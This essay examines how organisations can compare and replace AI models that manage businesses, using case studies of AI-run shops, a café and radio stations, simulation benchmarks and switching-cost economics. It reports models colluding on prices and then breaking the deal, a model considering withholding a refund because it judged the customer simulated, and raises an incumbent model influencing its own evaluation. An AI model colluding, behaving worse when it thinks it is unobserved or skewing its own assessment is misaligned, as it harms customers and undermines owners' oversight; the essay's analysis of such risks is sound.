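An organisation can ask a hundred copies of a candidate model for advice on a merger, but it can't copy itself to try both merging and not merging, so it never learns how the option it rejected would have turned out.

Suppose a model handles 100,000 support tickets a year and solves 80% of them. If the organisation gives half the tickets to a candidate model, it can usually detect a difference of 0.7 percentage points, according to the formula for A/B tests. Now suppose a model makes four strategic decisions a year, and the incumbent gets 60% of them right while the candidate would get 80% right. To detect that 20-point difference, the same formula requires about 82 decisions from each model, so the trial would take 41 years.

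An owner might settle for weaker evidence and let each model make two of the year's four decisions. The better model would finish ahead 46% of the time, tie 39% of the time and finish behind 15% of the time.

Real strategic decisions are even less informative, because this arithmetic assumes that each decision soon has a clear result that doesn't depend on the others. A new strategy may take three years to succeed or fail. If providers retire models after about a year, the organisation will no longer be able to use the model that chose the strategy by the time the result is known. Earlier decisions also affect later ones, so a candidate that takes over after a bad acquisition inherits the debt. And competitors respond only to the price that the incumbent actually charges, so a shadow trial can't show how they would react to a price cut that a candidate recommends.

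The owner can get more evidence by asking both models for predictions, such as next month's sales or whether a supplier will deliver on time. Twenty predictions a week from each model would give about 1,000 comparisons a year. These would show which model understands the business better, though a good forecaster may choose badly. The owner also can never check predictions about a plan that the company rejects.

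### What happened when AI models ran businesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by a Claude model. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models by having them run businesses, later moved the shop to Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5, and loss-making weeks became rare.

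The newer models probably explain some of the improvement, but nobody can tell how much. Over the same period, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. It also made the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Customers, mostly Anthropic's own staff, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones, under similar conditions.

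The Stockholm café is a clearer case of replacement. Andon Labs opened it in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000 and a manager called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona obtained permits and hired staff, but ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that none of the café's dishes used. By 12 May the café had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales.

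Andon Labs then replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because Gemini had agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders, said the café seemed to do better under GPT-5.5 but that it was "very hard to tell". Gemini had managed the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual attention, while GPT-5.5 took over a café that was already running. GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate, but it also turned down an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, an offer Petersson thought was probably worth accepting.

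Installing the new manager, which the café still calls Mona, seems to have been easier than finding out whether the change had helped. An organisation replacing a support model may instead learn within days which candidate is better, then spend weeks rebuilding its software.

The café's later results don't settle the question either. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned in revenue. With so few customers, the location or the menu could easily matter more than which model runs the café.

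Staff can also hide differences between AI managers by correcting the mistakes of whichever model is in charge, so that a good manager and a poor one produce similar results. Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive. By September the money was down to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A clerk there said "It's almost like I'm running the store", and sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to avoid leaving customers unattended.

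The nearest thing to copying a whole company was an experiment with radio stations. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes how Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a station each, with the same instructions and $20. The results varied widely, though each model ran only one station, so some of the variation may have been luck. The experiment was possible because a new station costs very little to set up, but nobody can duplicate an established company's customers, debts and reputation.

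### How far simulation can supply the missing trials

Even if a company can't repeat its own history, it can run a simulation more than once. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

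Five runs are far better than one, but they may not be enough to tell two good models apart. If luck moves the result of a single run by a standard deviation of 30%, the two models' averages would have to differ by about 37% before luck became an unlikely explanation. Running the simulation 50 times with copies of each model would cut that to about 12%, and the only obstacle is the cost of computing.

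Simulation can also catch a bad upgrade. Petersson reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable both did worse on Vending-Bench than the older Opus 4.7. He links Opus 4.8's lower score to Anthropic's decision to drop a part of its training that was meant to develop business skills. A shop that automatically switched to the newest Claude could have ended up with a worse manager, and its owner would have seen that risk by first running a simulation of a few years.

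Success in a simulation may not predict success in a real business. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, several times what the best models make. Yet after an AI had run a real vending machine in Anthropic's office for a year, Petersson told Fortune (2026) that it was doing so well that "I don't actually think humans can do much better". One is an estimate and the other an impression, so they may not conflict, but they give very different pictures of how close models are to human managers.

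Rivals are especially hard to simulate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of the test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but it might have placed differently against rivals that kept their word. A company choosing a manager needs to know how each candidate would do against the company's actual competitors, who are not in the simulation.

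Models may also behave differently if they detect a simulation. In one run, Fable considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and the decision would hurt no one. An owner can't tell from that run how Fable would treat a real customer.

Andon Labs has tried to reduce this problem by starting simulations from real events. It copies a business's records and the agent's history up to a chosen moment, and simulates everything after that. Petersson says that models could not recognise the simulation during the first few exchanges. The team used the method to replay a moment when Gemini, running a radio station, had agreed to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. Each model faced the request 25 times:

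| Model | How often it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | More than 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | Never |

The replay made a useful comparison possible from a single incident, although 25 refusals in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. The method also tests a candidate in the position it would inherit, with the incumbent's records and unfinished work.

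Simulation suits decisions with immediate results, such as whether to grant a request or pay an invoice. Strategies are much harder to test this way, because the simulation is most realistic just after it departs from real events. The effects of a merger appear years later, when everything that customers and rivals do in the simulation is invented. Simulation can therefore rule out a candidate that manages money badly or breaks the law, but it can't show which of two competent candidates has the better long-term plan.

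### What builds up around a model in charge

Replacing one of today's AI managers loses less knowledge than replacing a chief executive, who leaves with years of it. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a model starts each new session blank, so it depends on written records to continue its work. This can go badly wrong, as when Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules.

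This forgetfulness makes a manager worse but easier to replace. A candidate given the same files starts from almost the same position as the incumbent does each morning. This advantage will shrink if models get better memories, and could largely disappear if they learn by changing their own weights, as Byrnes expects.

Even now, some of the information an incumbent uses may never reach its successor. A supplier may have agreed to a discount in a phone call that nobody recorded. Security staff may also give the incumbent access to 40 company systems but an untested candidate access to only 10. The candidate will then look less capable than it is, because it has less information about the company.

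A model that runs a company for several years might also write procedures, software and software tests that its successor inherits. The successor may find the code hard to follow, as a new engineer would, and the tests cover only what the incumbent selected for testing. The more authority a model has, the more of the organisation a replacement may have to learn or rebuild.

Data from the incumbent's time in charge can also favour its decisions. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, the model concluded that they were the best hours because all sales had taken place within them. The café had never opened at any other time. A candidate that suggested opening in the evening would get no credit for it in a test based on the same sales data.

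An incumbent with this much access could also influence its own comparison with a candidate.

### Candidates that share the incumbent's faults

A newer model from the same provider is usually the easiest replacement to install, but it may have the fault that made the owner want a change. Claude Sonnet 3.7's eagerness to please led it to sell goods at a loss in Anthropic's shop. Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 were much better at ordinary trading, but Anthropic found that the same eagerness left them open to manipulation.

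Anthropic had the same problem when it added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as the shopkeeper's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop more per item than discounts did. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

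Models from different providers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more similar among models from the same developer, and also among the most accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

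These results come from test questions, and nobody has measured this for business strategy. If the pattern holds there, changing provider will correct fewer of the incumbent's errors than an owner might hope. In the earlier example of a bank's shadow trial, the candidate still failed 310 of the 400 requests that the incumbent had failed.

Some faults differ sharply between providers, as the replayed song request shows. A station that replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 would probably have solved that problem, but switching to Grok 4.3 would have made it worse. The owner therefore needs to test each candidate for the fault that prompted the search.

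### Competition before adoption and dependence after it

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where customers find it expensive to change supplier. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) surveys this work. Suppliers in these markets compete hard for new customers because they expect to have some power over those customers later.

Suppose two providers can each supply a model for two years at a cost of 100 a year, and moving from one to the other costs the customer 30. In the second year, the chosen provider can charge almost 130 without losing the customer. Both providers know this, so they compete in the first year by cutting their price to as little as 70. The customer pays 200 in total, the same as if switching were free.

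The early discount protects the customer only if both sides foresee how expensive switching will become. If the model takes on more of the company's work than anyone expected, the switching cost may reach 80. The provider can then charge 180 in the second year, and the customer pays 250 altogether. This could easily happen with an AI system that gradually gains authority. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that competition for new customers sometimes makes up for weak competition later, but that switching costs more often make competition weaker overall.

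Published price lists give customers some protection, because a provider that charges everyone the same price can't overcharge existing customers without putting off new ones. While the market is growing quickly, winning new customers is usually worth more than overcharging existing ones, which may help to explain why Anthropic cut the price of Claude Fable 5.2. That protection will weaken if growth slows, and it doesn't apply to large customers that negotiate their own contracts. Customers also depend on the provider for more than the price, since it can change the terms of use or retire the model.

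Second sourcing, in which a buyer insists on having two suppliers, is a traditional remedy. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, it wanted a second manufacturer, and Intel licensed the design to AMD. Farrell and Nancy Gallini showed in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988) that a monopolist may also gain by inviting in a competitor, because customers who expect competition later are more willing to pay the initial cost of adopting a product.

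AMD could make a chip that worked in the same computers. Models from different AI providers aren't interchangeable in this way, so a customer has to fit its prompts and software to each one. A customer can often buy the same closed model through several cloud companies, but this only protects against a failure at one of those companies. If the developer retires the model, all of them will eventually stop offering it.

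A model with downloadable weights comes closer to having a true second source, because many companies can run identical copies and the customer can keep its own. However, the customer may have to accept a less capable model, and will still need a different one if this model has a serious fault.

### Measures that keep replacement possible

An owner can give a permanent share of the work to a challenger, a standing candidate from another provider. Geelen and Hajda's model of succession supports this idea. In the model, boards promote insiders more often when searching for outsiders becomes cheaper, because they use the searches to replace weak successors early. By the time the chief executive leaves, the remaining successor usually looks better than an unknown outsider. An owner can likewise keep replacing the challenger as better AI models appear. The challenger's share should be fixed in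 advance, since an owner has little reason to study alternatives while the incumbent is succeeding.

Giving a challenger a small share of support tickets does little harm. If it handles 5% of 100,000 tickets a year and fails three percentage points more often than the incumbent, the organisation accepts 150 extra failures. A merger can't be divided this way, but a company with 40 shops could let the challenger run four of them. If luck makes shops' yearly profits vary by a standard deviation of 20%, the challenger's shops would have to earn about 21% more or less than the others for the company to distinguish the difference from luck. Results from four shops are also weak evidence of how the challenger would run the whole chain. A contest between executives who each lead a division has the same weakness.

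An organisation can test whether it can manage without its incumbent by rehearsing the switch, for example by handing control to the challenger for one week each quarter. The challenger would be in charge for about 8% of the year. If it did the job 5% less well, the organisation would lose about 0.4% of its yearly output, plus the staff time needed for each handover. A rehearsal should quickly expose a missing password or a program that works only with the incumbent. But it is a poor test of leadership, because the challenger can follow the incumbent's plans for a week. Staff who know the date can also prepare in ways that would be impossible in an emergency.

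The organisation can make a handover easier by keeping its records in ordinary documents and databases that any model can use, including the reasons for each important decision, and by holding contracts and accounts in its own name. Andon Labs already does part of this by formally employing the people who work in Luna's shop, so a change of model would not end anyone's contract. Keeping such records takes time, and the writer may leave out whatever seems obvious. If the incumbent model writes them, its explanations may also be incomplete or wrong. The organisation can test the records by giving them to another model and seeing whether it can carry on the work in a simulation.

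The organisation also needs some tests that the incumbent did not write and can't see. This is probably the most expensive measure, because it requires people who understand the business. If an expert needs two hours to write a realistic case and decide what a good response would be, 200 cases take ten weeks of full-time work, and some will go out of date as the business changes. Another model could write them faster, but it may miss the same problems as the incumbent. People miss problems too, and those who have worked under one AI manager for years may come to think its way of running the company is the correct one.
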